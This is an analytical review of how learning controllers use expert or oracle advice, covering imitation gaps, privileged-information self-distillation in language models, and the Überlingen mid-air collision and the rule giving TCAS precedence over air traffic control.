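
### Three rules for deciding when to ask

Avraham and Mirsky also tried to make the controller choose when to ask. They assumed that querying has a downside but didn't quantify it, since it would vary from one application to another. They aimed to keep failures low with as few queries as possible.

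The entropy rule is based on how uncertain the network is. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the entropy of the network's choice in state $s$ is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a^C \in A^C} p(s, a^C)\log p(s, a^C).$$

The rule compares this with the entropy the controller would expect to have after an answer, $H(s \mid \text{querying})$, which adds up the remaining uncertainty over the answers $a^o$ the oracle might give, weighted by how likely each answer is. The difference is the information gain, and the controller asks when the gain is above a threshold:

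$$IG(s) = H(s) - H(s \mid \text{querying}) > \beta_{ent}.$$

In a made-up example, a network gives each of two actions a 50% probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. If an answer would change those probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53, and a controller with a threshold of 0.5 would ask. A network that gives one action 95% has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so no answer can produce a gain of 0.5, and the controller won't ask even if the favored action is wrong. Avraham and Mirsky acknowledge this weakness. They add that the controller has to estimate the likely answers from its own network, because it doesn't know them in advance.

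The utility rule is simpler. Write $Learned(s)$ for the action the network would choose by itself. The controller asks whenever the network gives that action a probability no higher than a threshold $\beta_{util}$:

$$p\big(s, Learned(s)\big) \le \beta_{util}.$$

Despite its name, this rule does not estimate the value of following the oracle. It can fail when the harm from an action appears only several steps later, as happens in Strategy.

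The reinforcement-learning rule is meant to deal with delayed costs. It has no threshold. The controller learns a value $Q$ for asking and for not asking in each of its visible states, and does whichever has the higher value:

$$H_{RL}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \{Oracle(s),\, Learned(s)\}} Q(s, a).$$

A successful step earns 50 points, or 100 from the fifth success in a row onward, and a failed step loses 0.3. A single failure therefore matters very little if a long run of successes follows. In the made-up machines, failing first would earn about 9,700 points over 100 steps, and following the expert would earn about 20. The scheme deducts no points for asking, so the controller gains nothing by asking less often unless asking leads to failures.

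### Did the controller learn when not to ask?

Avraham and Mirsky conclude that "All heuristics learned when not to use the oracle." The figures below are percentages of failed steps for the two automata where the choice of oracle mattered. The entropy and utility rules allowed queries to the oracle in both training and test.

| Automaton and oracle | No oracle | Always ask | Entropy | Utility | RL, training only | RL, training and test |
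|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, expert | 48.8 | 99.0 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Strategy, teacher | 47.1 | 1.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 8.3 |
| Combination Lock, expert | 98.5 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Combination Lock, teacher | 98.3 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

With the expert in Strategy, the rules avoid most or all of the harm. The controller fails on 49% to 56% of steps instead of 99%. But this is no improvement over a controller with no oracle, because these rules can only choose between the expert's answer and the network's own. In Strategy the network alone does no better than chance, so setting the expert aside at the decisive step returns the controller to chance.

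It's also doubtful that controllers using the entropy and utility rules learned anything about the expert. Neither rule has a term for the oracle's past record. A controller that had learned when the oracle was unhelpful should have done much better with the teacher, whose advice in Strategy was nearly perfect. But the entropy rule gives 51.4% with the expert and 51.8% with the teacher, and the utility rule gives 49.1% and 52.6%. The simplest explanation is that these controllers didn't ask either oracle at the step that mattered, so they missed the teacher's excellent advice as well as the expert's harmful advice.

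With the reinforcement-learning rule, the controller failed on 8.3% of test steps when it could ask the teacher and 56.0% when it could ask the expert, so the rule did respond to which oracle it had. Avraham and Mirsky attribute its success with the teacher to its having learned to ask in the state that calls for a deliberate failure. They also say that it was the only rule that learned to ask at the right times during the test.

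It wasn't reliable, though. The standard deviation with the expert was 19 points, which would fit four runs failing on about 48% of steps and a fifth on about 90%. With the teacher it was 18 points, which would fit four runs near zero and one near 40%. Five runs are too few to show how often this rule would let the expert do serious damage.

The query counts make the claim even harder to accept. Avraham and Mirsky counted queries in each training episode of Combination Lock, and report similar trends in the other automata. The controller often learned to make only a few queries to the teacher, but it kept querying the expert more often. A controller that had learned not to use the expert would show the opposite pattern. Rules based on uncertainty could easily lead to more queries to the less helpful oracle, because a useful answer makes the network more confident, while a useless one leaves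 it unsure and the controller asks again.

The entropy rule sometimes failed in Combination Lock even with the teacher. Each run failed on either 0% or 98.5% of steps, so the average of 39.6% means about two runs in five ended in the sink. The utility rule avoided this, with a failure rate that Avraham and Mirsky give as 0.39% in their text and 0.99% in their table. Both are close to zero, so the mismatch doesn't change the comparison, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences elsewhere in the results.

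### A more realistic test, without the expert

These results all come from small machines designed to be difficult. Avraham and Mirsky, who presented the study at an IEEE conference on AI and data analytics in June 2025, also tried their rules in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely.

| Lunar Lander | Failure rate (%) | Queries (out of 200) | Total reward |
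|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 34.3 | 0 | 212.3 |
| Random actions | 50.5 | 0 | −123.6 |
| Always ask, in training only | 21.9 | 200 | 205.1 |
| Always ask, in training and test | 0 | 200 | 213.1 |
| Entropy | 27.5 | 17.8 | 206.2 |
| Utility | 23.9 | 19.7 | 208.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.6 | 189.7 | 207.6 |

The entropy and utility rules had failure rates fairly close to that of the controller that always asked in training but not in the test, and they made less than a tenth as many queries. Their failure rates were still 24% to 29%, while the controller that also always asked in the test had no failures, so Avraham and Mirsky are wrong to call the rules' rates very similar to that controller's. The query counts seem to refer to training, because the controller that asked only in training is also listed with 200.

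The reinforcement-learning rule used almost every query available, which is unsurprising because its reward includes no penalty for asking. It also had the highest failure rate of the three.

In Lunar Lander, always asking the oracle removed every failure but barely raised total reward, from 212.3 to 213.1. Avraham and Mirsky call the failure rate an intrinsic measure and the reward an external one, and a pair can agree more often without landing any better. The controller without an oracle was already doing the task about as well as the one that always asked.

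Lunar Lander includes no expert condition, so it can't show whether the harm in Strategy would also occur in a more natural task. The study's evidence that always asking an expert can be worse than never asking therefore comes from one small automaton. This proves that it can happen but doesn't show how common such situations are. No human answered queries in any of the tests. A real driver would see only her own part of the system and would also sometimes misjudge her own next move.

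### Was it the wrong question?

A natural objection is that neither the expert nor the practice of relying on it was at fault. The controller needed to know what it should do itself over the whole task, but it asked what would be best for the black box to do next and treated the reply as an answer to the first question. On this view, the remedy is to ask a better question, and the experiment has no bearing on whether a controller should rely on a well-informed overseer.

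The results support this objection. Always asking the teacher did no noticeable harm while the teacher was available, and in Strategy and Combination Lock it removed nearly all the failures. The same fully obedient controller failed on 99% of steps or on 1%, depending only on what the oracle's answers were about. The experiment is therefore not evidence against obeying an overseer who understands the whole system and advises on the whole task.

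But the wrong question here is also the one a designer would be most likely to ask. Avraham and Mirsky introduce queries as a way to ask the black box itself about its next move, since in many applications the black box is a cooperative person. In the lane-change example, that person is the driver. She knows whether she is about to change lanes, but she probably doesn't know how the car's software combines her choice with its own, or which of her moves will leave the software stuck three steps later. An oracle that knows all of this is much harder to find, and designers who had one could often build its knowledge into the controller and would then have less need to ask.

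A controller may also be unable to tell which kind of answer it is getting. In the made-up machines, the expert says *a* and the teacher says *b*, and neither reply shows whether it concerns the next step or the whole task. At first the expert even looks like the better adviser, because following it succeeds and following the teacher fails. Avraham and Mirsky suggest, as future work, that the controller should work out the oracle's type at run time and adapt its rule for asking.

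Another remedy is to change how the controller uses the answer. The expert's answer in Strategy is true, and it concerns something the controller can't see. In the made-up machines, the answer "*a*" means that the black box is still in its first state. A controller that knew how the two machines fit together could infer that this was the point where a failure could happen, and choose *b*. The answer does harm only when the controller treats it as an instruction rather than as a fact about its partner. So the objection is right that the expert was answering a different question, but the failures also depended on the controller always following the answer.

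## When the expert acts on facts the controller cannot see

In Strategy, the expert harmed performance while the controller was still consulting it. An expert can also harm performance after it is no longer available. Designers often train a controller to copy an expert that sees more than the controller ever will, such as a route planner with the whole map. Even if every choice the planner makes is the best one for the entire task, the controller can learn a policy that is unsuitable without the map.

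*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) explains why this happens. It uses the term "imitation gap" for both the difference between the expert's policy and the copy and the resulting loss of score.

### What a copy of the expert learns

The full state is $s$, and the controller observes only part of it, $o = f(s)$. Many states can produce the same observation. The expert chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi^E(a \mid s)$, which may depend on anything in $s$. The controller's probability $p(a \mid o)$ can depend only on $o$.

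Imitation training penalizes the controller for giving a low probability to what the expert does. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, and its average over all the states that look like $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_a \pi^E(a \mid S)\log p(a \mid o)\,\Big|\, f(S)=o\Big] = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid o)\log p(a \mid o),$$

where $\bar\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}[\pi^E(a \mid S) \mid f(S)=o]$ is the expert's policy averaged over the states that the controller can't tell apart. The two sides are equal because $\log p(a \mid o)$ is the same in all of those states. The right side can also be written as

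$$H(\bar\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged expert, which the controller can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when $p = \bar\pi$ and positive otherwise. If the network can represent any policy based on $o$, a perfectly trained controller therefore reproduces the expert's average behavior.

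Suppose a remote expert with a roadside camera restricts a lane change in 30% of the moments that look identical to the car, because of motorcycles that only the camera shows. A car that copies the expert's rate exactly will restrict at random in 30% of these moments, so it will allow 70% of the dangerous lane changes. More training examples would only bring the car's restriction rate closer to 30%.

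Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, adopt a rule from robotics that a learner can safely copy a better-informed expert if it can reconstruct the expert's extra facts from what it perceives. In their example, a driving program that sees the exact layout of a scene trains a second program that has only a camera. The second program can recover the layout from the image, so it has no important hidden facts to average over.

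When the controller can't recover the facts the expert acts on, the losses can build up over many steps. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with positions from $-N$ to $N$. The controller starts in the middle, and the goal is at an end chosen at random. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it. A controller that imitates the expert but can see only $i$ squares steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. With $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking toward one end, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes 19 on average.

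Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version by varying how far the expert and the controller could see. Controllers came close to the best possible result when the expert saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the expert saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences in sight didn't always produce the worst controllers.

### Poisoned Doors

In their clearest example, Poisoned Doors, a controller faces $N$ doors and may open one. The first door has a fixed code that the controller has to discover by trial and error. Opening it earns 1 point, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, is worth 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2 points.

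The expert knows which unlocked door is the good one and always opens it. It never touches the coded door. A controller that copies the expert sees the good door turn up equally often in every unlocked position, so it opens an unlocked door at random. One of these $N-1$ doors pays 2 and the other $N-2$ cost 2, which gives an expected score of

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

| Number of doors | Expert | Coded door | Copy of the expert |
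|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | −1.96 |

The coded door is the best choice for anyone who doesn't know where the 2 points are, but it is the only choice the expert never demonstrates. Training the copy further on rewards may not fix this. Weihs and colleagues point out that the copy would first have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

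The expert's advice here is sound. A controller that could ask the expert every time and always obeyed would score 2, the highest possible score. The harm occurs when the controller can ask the expert during training but not during use.

Suppose there are four doors and the expert is available in only a share $q$ of episodes, with the controller using its copied policy in the others. The controller's average score is $2q - 0.67(1-q)$, which beats the 1 point from the coded door only if the expert answers in more than 62.5% of episodes. A controller that obeyed the expert when it could and otherwise entered the code would average $1+q$, so it would never do worse than always using the coded door.

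### An expert that never has to look

Without the expert, a controller often has to find out for itself what the expert knew. The expert's demonstrations can't teach it how, because the expert already knows where the goal is and has no reason to look for it. In the corridor, for example, the expert never walks to an end and turns back.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two closed doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. A player can listen at the doors before opening one, but loses 1 point for doing so. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door without listening. A player that copies the expert also skips listening, but it doesn't know where the tiger is, so it opens each door half the time and averages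 $-45\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. If listening always reveals the tiger, a player who listens first earns $10\gamma - 1$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the listener earns about 9 points and the copy averages about −45.

They also describe a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. People judge ripeness partly by touch, which the robot lacks. When the robot is unsure whether a fruit is ripe, it would help to turn the fruit around and look at the other side, but nobody demonstrates this because a person can just feel the fruit.

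Asking an oracle is another way to gather information. An expert that already has the facts doesn't ask, so a controller that learns only from the expert's demonstrations won't learn when to ask.

### Copying only where the controller can

ADVISOR, the remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, makes the controller copy the expert only in states where a copy could succeed. Elsewhere, the controller learns from rewards. To tell these states apart, they train an auxiliary program that sees what the controller sees and does nothing but imitate. The distance $d(s)$ between the expert's choice and the auxiliary program's choice then sets a weight $w(s)$ in the training loss:

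$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(s)\,L_{\text{copy}}(s) + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}.$$

In Poisoned Doors with four doors, the auxiliary program can only give each unlocked door a probability of one third, so its KL divergence from the expert's definite choice is $\log 3$. With an illustrative $\alpha = 5$, the weight on copying the expert is $3^{-5}$, or 0.4%, and training relies almost entirely on rewards. In a state where the auxiliary program gives the expert's action a probability of 95%, the weight on copying is 77%.

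The table compares ADVISOR with other training methods. The first three rows show average rewards, with a maximum of 1 in the lava tasks, and the last two show percentages of successful episodes.

| Task | Rewards only | Copying only | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava Crossing | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava Crossing, "Once Switch" version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
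| Finding a point in a simulated home | 79.0 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| Finding an object in a simulated home | 31.6 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

ADVISOR's advantage is largest in Poisoned Doors and the switch task, but Weihs and colleagues designed some of their tasks to contain an imitation gap. The navigation tasks are better evidence that the problem matters outside tasks designed that way. In the object search, training on rewards alone succeeded slightly more often than ADVISOR, though ADVISOR did better on a measure that also counts the length of the route. Weihs and colleagues' statement that ADVISOR matched or beat every alternative therefore isn't quite true of that task.

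In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman and colleagues (2023) also fall back on rewards. They train one program to copy the expert and use the score that program can expect from each state to guide a second program's exploration.

Vuorio and colleagues address the harder case in which the controller never observes a reward. Their method first infers the expert's goal from the demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden facts. The designer then supplies a rough estimate of the penalty for exploring in ways the expert never did. Finally, the controller practises in a simulator to find the policy that does best on average, given what it doesn't know. In the tiger game, it would learn from the expert that gold is good and tigers are bad, and from the designer that listening carries only a small penalty.

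The designer's estimate is the weak point, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about it. But it may not need to be precise. In the tiger game with $\gamma$ close to 1, for example, listening is better than guessing as long as listening costs less than 55 points.

### An expert that gives advice the controller could have reached

The remaining option is to change the expert. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) trains language-model agents with a method called LEAP. An agent attempts a task, and an expert model with privileged information corrects the reasoning and actions in the failed attempts. The agent trains on the corrections and tries again. The expert is told to use the hidden facts without revealing them. If a mug is in a cabinet, for instance, the expert should teach the agent to search the places where mugs usually are, rather than send it straight to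 the cabinet.

Choudhury and Sodhi prove a bound that shows what is at stake. Over $T$ steps, the best agent that LEAP produces has a total score $J(\pi)$ that satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - C\,(\epsilon + \delta).$$

Here $J(\pi^E)$ is the expert's total score, and $C$ reflects how hard it is to recover after departing from the expert's choices. The gap $\epsilon$ measures how far those choices are from the best policy that uses only the agent's own history, and $\delta$ is the error left over from training. Letting the expert use more hidden facts raises its score but also raises $\epsilon$.

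The effect was large in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Agents taught by the same expert model with the same hidden facts succeeded in 73.1% of games when the expert made minimal use of those facts, 91% when it made moderate use and 5.2% when it used them too freely.

With the moderate setting, Llama3-8B, a small model, rose from 65.7% to 91.8% on unfamiliar games. GPT-4o, the much larger model that served as its expert, scored 65.7% when it played as an ordinary agent. Llama3-8B also outscored GPT-4o in online shopping (61.8% against 58.4%) and in a coding task (71.8% against 71.3%). The coding difference is too small to rely on, because the agent's ALFWorld score fell by more than 7 points and then recovered between rounds of training.

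Choudhury and Sodhi also replaced GPT-4o with a copy of Llama3-8B that had the hidden facts. The agent still improved, from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and eventually to 91.8%. A model can therefore improve by learning from a copy of itself whose only advantage is extra information.

### Language models taught by a copy that has seen the solution

Much of the 2026 work on language models builds on this idea in a method called on-policy self-distillation. The model in training, the student, reads a problem and writes an attempt. A frozen copy of the student reads the problem together with a worked solution. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the student's attempt, the copy assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's.

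The copy gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary training on rewards gives one score per attempt. After training, the student has to work without the copy or the solution, so this setup has the same structure as Poisoned Doors.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the averaging result for this setting. Write $z$ for the problem and the attempt so far, $R$ for the hidden solution, and $q$ for the copy's probabilities. The best the student can do is

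$$p^\star(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(\cdot \mid z, R)\big].$$

The remaining loss is the mutual information between the copy's next token and the hidden solution, which measures how much the copy's choices depend on information the student can't see.

This fits mathematics less well than it fits the tiger game. A math problem usually determines its own answer, and if each problem in the training set comes with one solution, there is nothing to average over. A student with unlimited time could work out everything the copy knows, but a real student has to search for it by trying an approach, checking the result and going back. A copy that can see the solution can skip the search, just as the expert in the tiger game has no need to listen.

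*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this can do harm. The researchers trained five "thinking models", which reason at length before answering, on 15,000 math problems, giving the copy the full solution to each. They then tested the models on 90 competition problems, averaging the results of 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Correct before training (%) | Correct after (%) | Relative change |
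|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

All five models got worse, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern. The widely cited loss of "up to 17%" is the largest of the five and is relative to the starting score; the absolute loss is 6.4 points.

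The losses depended on how long the models could think. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they matched or fell below their old scores, and their answers were much shorter. The copy with the solution also wrote short answers, but it still solved problems at a high rate because it had the solution. The trained models had learned to write short answers from the copy, but they had to solve the problems without that information.

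Kaur and colleagues suggest that the copy discourages the student from reconsidering. In one test, they replaced the copy with a larger model that could see the answer and had it score the student's attempts. In an attempt that reached the correct answer, the larger model gave the student's word "but" a probability hundreds of thousands of times lower than the student had. After self-distillation, words such as "check" and "verify" appeared 17% less often per thousand tokens, but words that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually", appeared only about 2% less often. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the lost words caused the lower scores.

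### Is the information at fault, or the training?

Robert and Qader conclude from this work that the harm comes from the nature of the privileged information, not from self-distillation itself. The best evidence for their view is a control in which Kaur and colleagues replaced the copy with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B saw only the problem, its feedback raised the student, Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 39.2%. When it also saw the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%. Both runs used the same models and the same limit on attempt length, so the solution must have made the difference. Showing the copy only the final answer also did less damage than showing it the full solution.

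That last finding does not fit well with Robert and Qader's own ranking, which lists the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a copy. They admit that the literature only partly supports the ranking.

Other experiments show that the same information can help or harm depending on how the training uses it. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave the copy the same solutions in two conditions. The student's later scores with thinking switched on went up when it had written short, direct attempts during training, and went down when it had written long thinking attempts. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two conditions also differed in how much of each attempt the copy's feedback covered.

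Zhang and colleagues also cast doubt on the explanation about reconsidering. The copy discouraged words such as "wait" in both conditions, including the one where the student improved. Weakening that pressure barely changed how often the student used those words.

When self-distillation helps, the solution often contributes little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points by learning from a copy given no solution, 1.7 from one given the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 from one given a polished solution. The extra 1.3 points from the solution are not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found that solutions to other problems helped more than the correct ones. Qwen3-8B, answering without its thinking mode, averaged 35.6%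 on four math tests before training, 59.5% after learning from a copy given the correct solutions, and 67.6% after learning from a copy given solutions to other problems.

A student can improve without the solution if the copy has thinking mode on and the student has it off, because the copy's feedback then passes on reasoning habits the model already has. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the untrained model never solved when answering directly but solved 62% of the time with thinking mode on. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the reported gains to overfitting or to the transfer of existing reasoning behavior.

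These results come from math and similar tests. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on tasks where a model acts step by step. Observations from the environment, strategies that took account of the student's mistakes, and detailed examples often did help, though less consistently for thinking models.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested where seeing the solution stops helping the copy. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times out of 12, the copy's success rate rose from 1% to 64% once it saw the solution. It also reached the right answer from a flawed attempt 88.5% of the time, up from 66%. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed copies of three sizes partial attempts that contained an error, and asked whether the work was correct so far,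 the copies with the solution caught the error in only 13% to 25.5% of cases. The copy could reach the right answer without noticing where the student had gone wrong, which makes it a poor judge of the student's individual steps.

In the same study, students that answered without thinking did better when the copy hadn't seen the solution, by 15 points for Qwen3-4B and 9 for Qwen3-8B. That comparison can't be made for students that train and work with thinking on, because a copy without the solution would be identical to the student and have nothing to teach it. When the copy had seen the solution, standard self-distillation left these students 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the feedback that comes only from the solution, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above.

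Robert and Qader are right that adding the solution can turn a gain into a loss. But if they mean that the training method plays no part in the loss, they are wrong, because the purified variant gave the copy the same kind of information and avoided the loss by filtering what reached the student.

Hossain and colleagues propose a different filter, which resembles ADVISOR. They cut off the student's attempts partway and let either the student or the informed copy finish them. On attempts that had originally failed, the copy reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student, Qwen3-1.7B, 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The copy therefore relies on its hidden knowledge mainly in failed attempts. About 70% of the training is on attempts that never reach a correct answer.

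Their method, OASIS, trains the student only on attempts that ended correctly, where the student has a realistic chance of matching the copy. It improved three sizes of Qwen3 by 3.2 to 3.8 points, while the gain from standard self-distillation shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. OASIS has to generate many more attempts to find enough correct ones. It also discards failed attempts, from which a student may have the most to learn. Robert and Qader cite an analysis that found this kind of training helps mainly on attempts that go wrong.

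## When the overseer lacks a fact the controller has

An expert who knows more than the controller can mislead it, but the gap can also run the other way, as when the remote supervisor with the roadside camera sees all the traffic but not that the car's tires are slipping. Her advice to *change* is then wrong, because the car has the one fact that decides the matter. (Trainers prepare guide dogs for this by teaching them to refuse a command to step in front of traffic.)

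Write $x$ for what the overseer knows, $y$ for the fact that only the controller has, and $a_x$ for the action that looks best given $x$ alone. The loss from obeying her is

$$L(x,y) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x,y] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_x)\mid x,y].$$

The loss is zero whenever $y$ wouldn't change the choice, so most facts that the controller has and the overseer lacks do no harm. The loss may therefore be confined to rare cases, and the overseer's record can still look excellent.

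An overseer can also have the extra facts and weigh them wrongly. Most evidence on this comes from studies of people who can overrule an algorithm. The best-documented case of an overseer lacking a fact is an air accident.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. Within seconds of each other, an air traffic control officer in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend and the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit had instructed them to climb. The crew followed the officer's instruction.

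Aviation calls the Zurich officer a controller, but in the terms of shared control he was the overseer. He directed all the traffic in his airspace, and his instructions were in principle binding. The machine was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, a rule-based system that picks up signals from nearby aircraft and calculates whether their paths will come too close. At cruising height it warns of traffic when the closest approach is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft or query anyone for advice, so the pilots had to choose between its advisory and the officer's instruction.

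The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the times to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich officer starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
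| 29 | The officer repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

### What each of them knew

The officer had the wider view, with flight plans and a radar picture of the whole region. But he was working alone while a colleague rested, and he was moving between two screens and two radio frequencies to guide a third aircraft to a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut his direct telephone lines. Officers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

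The officer didn't know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. No automatic link carried the advisories to the ground, so he depended on the crews to report them. One of the Boeing's two pilots was away from his seat when the advisory came, and then the frequency was busy, so the crew didn't report it until 23 seconds later. The officer missed the report because another aircraft was calling him on his second frequency. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he could not have seen the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, concluded that he had solved the problem, and turned back to the third aircraft.

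TCAS had fresher information about the two aircraft and had settled which way each should go. It had no information about the officer's instruction.

The Tupolev's crew knew about both orders. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the officer. The BFU suggests that the captain may not have known TCAS well enough to realize that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite order. The crew also had a sign that the officer's information was wrong, because he told them the traffic was ahead to their right and the copilot said, correctly, that it was on the left. But the officer had now told them to descend twice, and the repetition seemed to confirm that the decision was correct.

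### Either source alone would have been enough

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the officer's instruction came too late to keep the required distance but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the officer.

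| Tupolev's action | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, as TCAS ordered | Safe | Safe |
| Descend, as the officer ordered | Collision | Safe |

The top right cell follows from arithmetic. Climbing at the required 1,500 feet a minute after a reaction time of five seconds, the Tupolev would have gained roughly 700 feet before the paths crossed. Climbing was therefore safe whether or not the Boeing followed its own advisory, while descending was safe only if the Boeing ignored it. The officer's order was reasonable given what he knew, but he did not know that the Boeing might be following an advisory, which is the case in the left-hand column.

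TCAS was also missing information, because it had no way to detect that the Tupolev's crew was obeying someone else. The version on board could reverse its orders if a crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two were descending at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision less than 100 feet of altitude separated them, so TCAS did not reverse its orders. Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. Eurocontrol found that the changed version would have reversed the orders in time to avoid the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new one.

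The missing fact only partly explains the accident. The BFU named both the officer's late instruction and the crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as immediate causes. The officer should have given the instruction at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and TCAS would then not have activated. The investigators also blamed the Zurich company's management, which had for years let officers work alone at night.

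### The rule that gave the machine precedence

The written rules hadn't settled which order took priority. ICAO (2002), the UN civil aviation agency, pointed out in a letter to its member states that training guidance from 1997 advised pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. But ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes.

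In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory whatever instruction air traffic control gave before, during or after it. ICAO approved amended procedures for 2003, under which a pilot must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from the ground, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

ICAO's reason was that air traffic control may not know that an advisory exists and may unintentionally contradict it. ICAO had found the same pattern in a second accident, in which the crew received a conflicting instruction and flew against TCAS. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, air traffic control's radar also updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The notice also warned pilots not to disregard an advisory because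 they could see the other aircraft, since they might be looking at the wrong one.

The rule puts TCAS above air traffic control only while a collision threatens, which is less than a minute, and only for climbing and descending. A pilot may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over it. The overseer is still better informed for the rest of the flight, so the crew goes back to the officer's instructions once the danger has passed.

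A fixed rule is faster to apply than weighing every answer as evidence, though it may look crude, and the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds. It also makes a pilot more predictable, which matters because the other aircraft's advisory is only sound if this one complies. A crew that weighs the two orders and correctly judges the officer to be more reliable on most nights can still fly into an aircraft that is following its own TCAS order.

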